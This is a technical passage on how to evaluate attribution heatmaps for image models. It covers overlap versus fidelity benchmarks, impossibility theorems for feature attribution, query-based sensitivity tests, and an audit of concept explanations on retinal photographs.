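Overlap with annotated parts is the easiest result to understand and to misread. A faithful map can score badly because the model's evidence lies outside the annotated region, as with the butterfly on the leaf. A benchmark based on overlap therefore favors maps that match people's expectations, whether or not they show what the model used.

Guided backpropagation is an example. On 752 ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues compared its class heatmaps with those of other methods, using the pointing game for localisation and their fidelity score, which depends on removing pixels. These are the results for VGG16:

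| Method | Pointing game | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.022 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.175 |

Guided backpropagation locates the object more often than gradient saliency does, but its ranking of pixels is almost unrelated to how much the network's output depends on them. Objects tend to have sharp edges, so a method that mostly highlights edges will often locate the object.

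Low overlap can mislead too. Vanian and colleagues named their concepts using overlap with facial regions, sensitivity scores and visual inspection. "Fake-mouth" had an overlap of only 0.07 with the lower lip, its best match. "Fake-eyes" overlapped more with each eyebrow (0.03) than with each eye (0.01). The names could still be reasonable, because a coarse map spreads far beyond a part as small as an eye, so its overlap would be low even if it were centred there. For small parts, a better test is whether the map's peak falls closer to the named part than to its neighbours.

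### What no attribution method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that good mathematical properties can't, in general, replace experiments for attribution methods that have two popular properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

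The idea is easiest to see with a single input $x$, which is 1 in our image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the change in the output, $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Consider three functions that all start at 0:

| Path of the function from 0 to 1 | Attribution at 1 | Effect of a slightly larger input |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
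| Rises to 1.5 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 at the midpoint, then stays there | 1 | No change |

(Each function continues in the same way just beyond 1.) Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which function the model uses, so they can't predict what a small change will do.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an image, for example "a watermark affects the output" and "it doesn't". Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity that of saying no when it is no. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

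$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a suitable piecewise linear function elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

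The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. The researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of three small image datasets and checking whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a single pixel. Integrated gradients, SHAP, gradients and the other methods they tried all performed close to guessing. But people rarely read a heatmap to learn about one pixel, and the experiments didn't test whole regions such as wings, although the theorem also covers groups of inputs.

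Despite this result, all these methods describe linear models correctly. Only linear steps follow the last feature map of a CAM-type network, so a contribution map at that layer correctly predicts how a change to the feature vectors would affect the class score, though not how a change to the pixels would. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test for whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. It tries $n$ random values and answers yes if any of them moves the output far enough. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

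$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The researchers estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark at once needs about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Hiding whole regions is a version of the same approach that takes less computation. It has no such guarantee, but it directly tests the change we care about.

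*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that a ranking of correlated features, such as a bird's head and its wing, cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate networks may rely on these features differently, one more on the head and the other more on the wing. A faithful ranking must then differ between the networks, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the head and wing unranked relative to each other, which makes it incomplete. When someone retrains a model regularly, a change in the order of two correlated concepts may therefore reflect a real change in the model rather than an error in the heatmap.

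### An audit of retinal concepts

ConceptSMILE applies several of these ideas to the same images. Mollapour and colleagues used 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four datasets, and tested three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images.

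They divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly a mask affected the concept's own region and how much the concept score changed. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05:

| Dataset | MedSAM: lesion | MedSAM: vessels | MedSAM: disc | Qwen: lesion | Qwen: vessels | Qwen: disc |
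|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 0.62* | 0.50 | 0.39* | 0.45 | 0.60* | 0.22 |
| APTOS | 0.54* | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.58* | 0.38 |
| ODIR | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.59* | 0.17 |
| IDRiD | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.71* | 0.32 |

Neither model was more faithful overall. Qwen's vessel scores changed when the vessels were masked in all four datasets, but its lesion scores never changed reliably when the lesions were masked. MedSAM did better on lesions, but the result was significant in only two datasets. A second way of weighting the masks made one more result significant, for MedSAM's optic disc on IDRiD, so the borderline results are weak evidence.

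The correlations also lack the control from the wing example. Suppose a score falls in proportion to the total area hidden, wherever the mask is. With seven equal regions, each hidden half the time, the score change would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$ with the masking of any one region. Many values in the table are around that level or lower. For a concept that covers four of the seven regions, the correlation would be 0.76. Vessels spread across much of the retina, so Qwen's high values for them might partly reflect the total area hidden. MedSAM's values for vessels are lower, so covering a large area doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

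High faithfulness again did not guarantee good localisation. On IDRiD, Qwen's vessel scores had the highest correlation in the table, but the regions that influenced them matched the real vessels barely better than chance (0.51, where 0.5 is chance). MedSAM's regions matched better (0.76), but its correlation was only 0.41. Qwen's localisation results for HRF and APTOS are best left aside, because many are identical to figures the paper reports elsewhere for a different measure, which suggests a copying error.

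Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, with 1 meaning no change. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored at least 0.96 with the date in every dataset. With the logo, they scored at least 0.91 in three datasets but only 0.45 on IDRiD. Testing only one mark in one dataset could have missed this drop. The test is easy to repeat because it needs no annotations and only one extra image for each mark.
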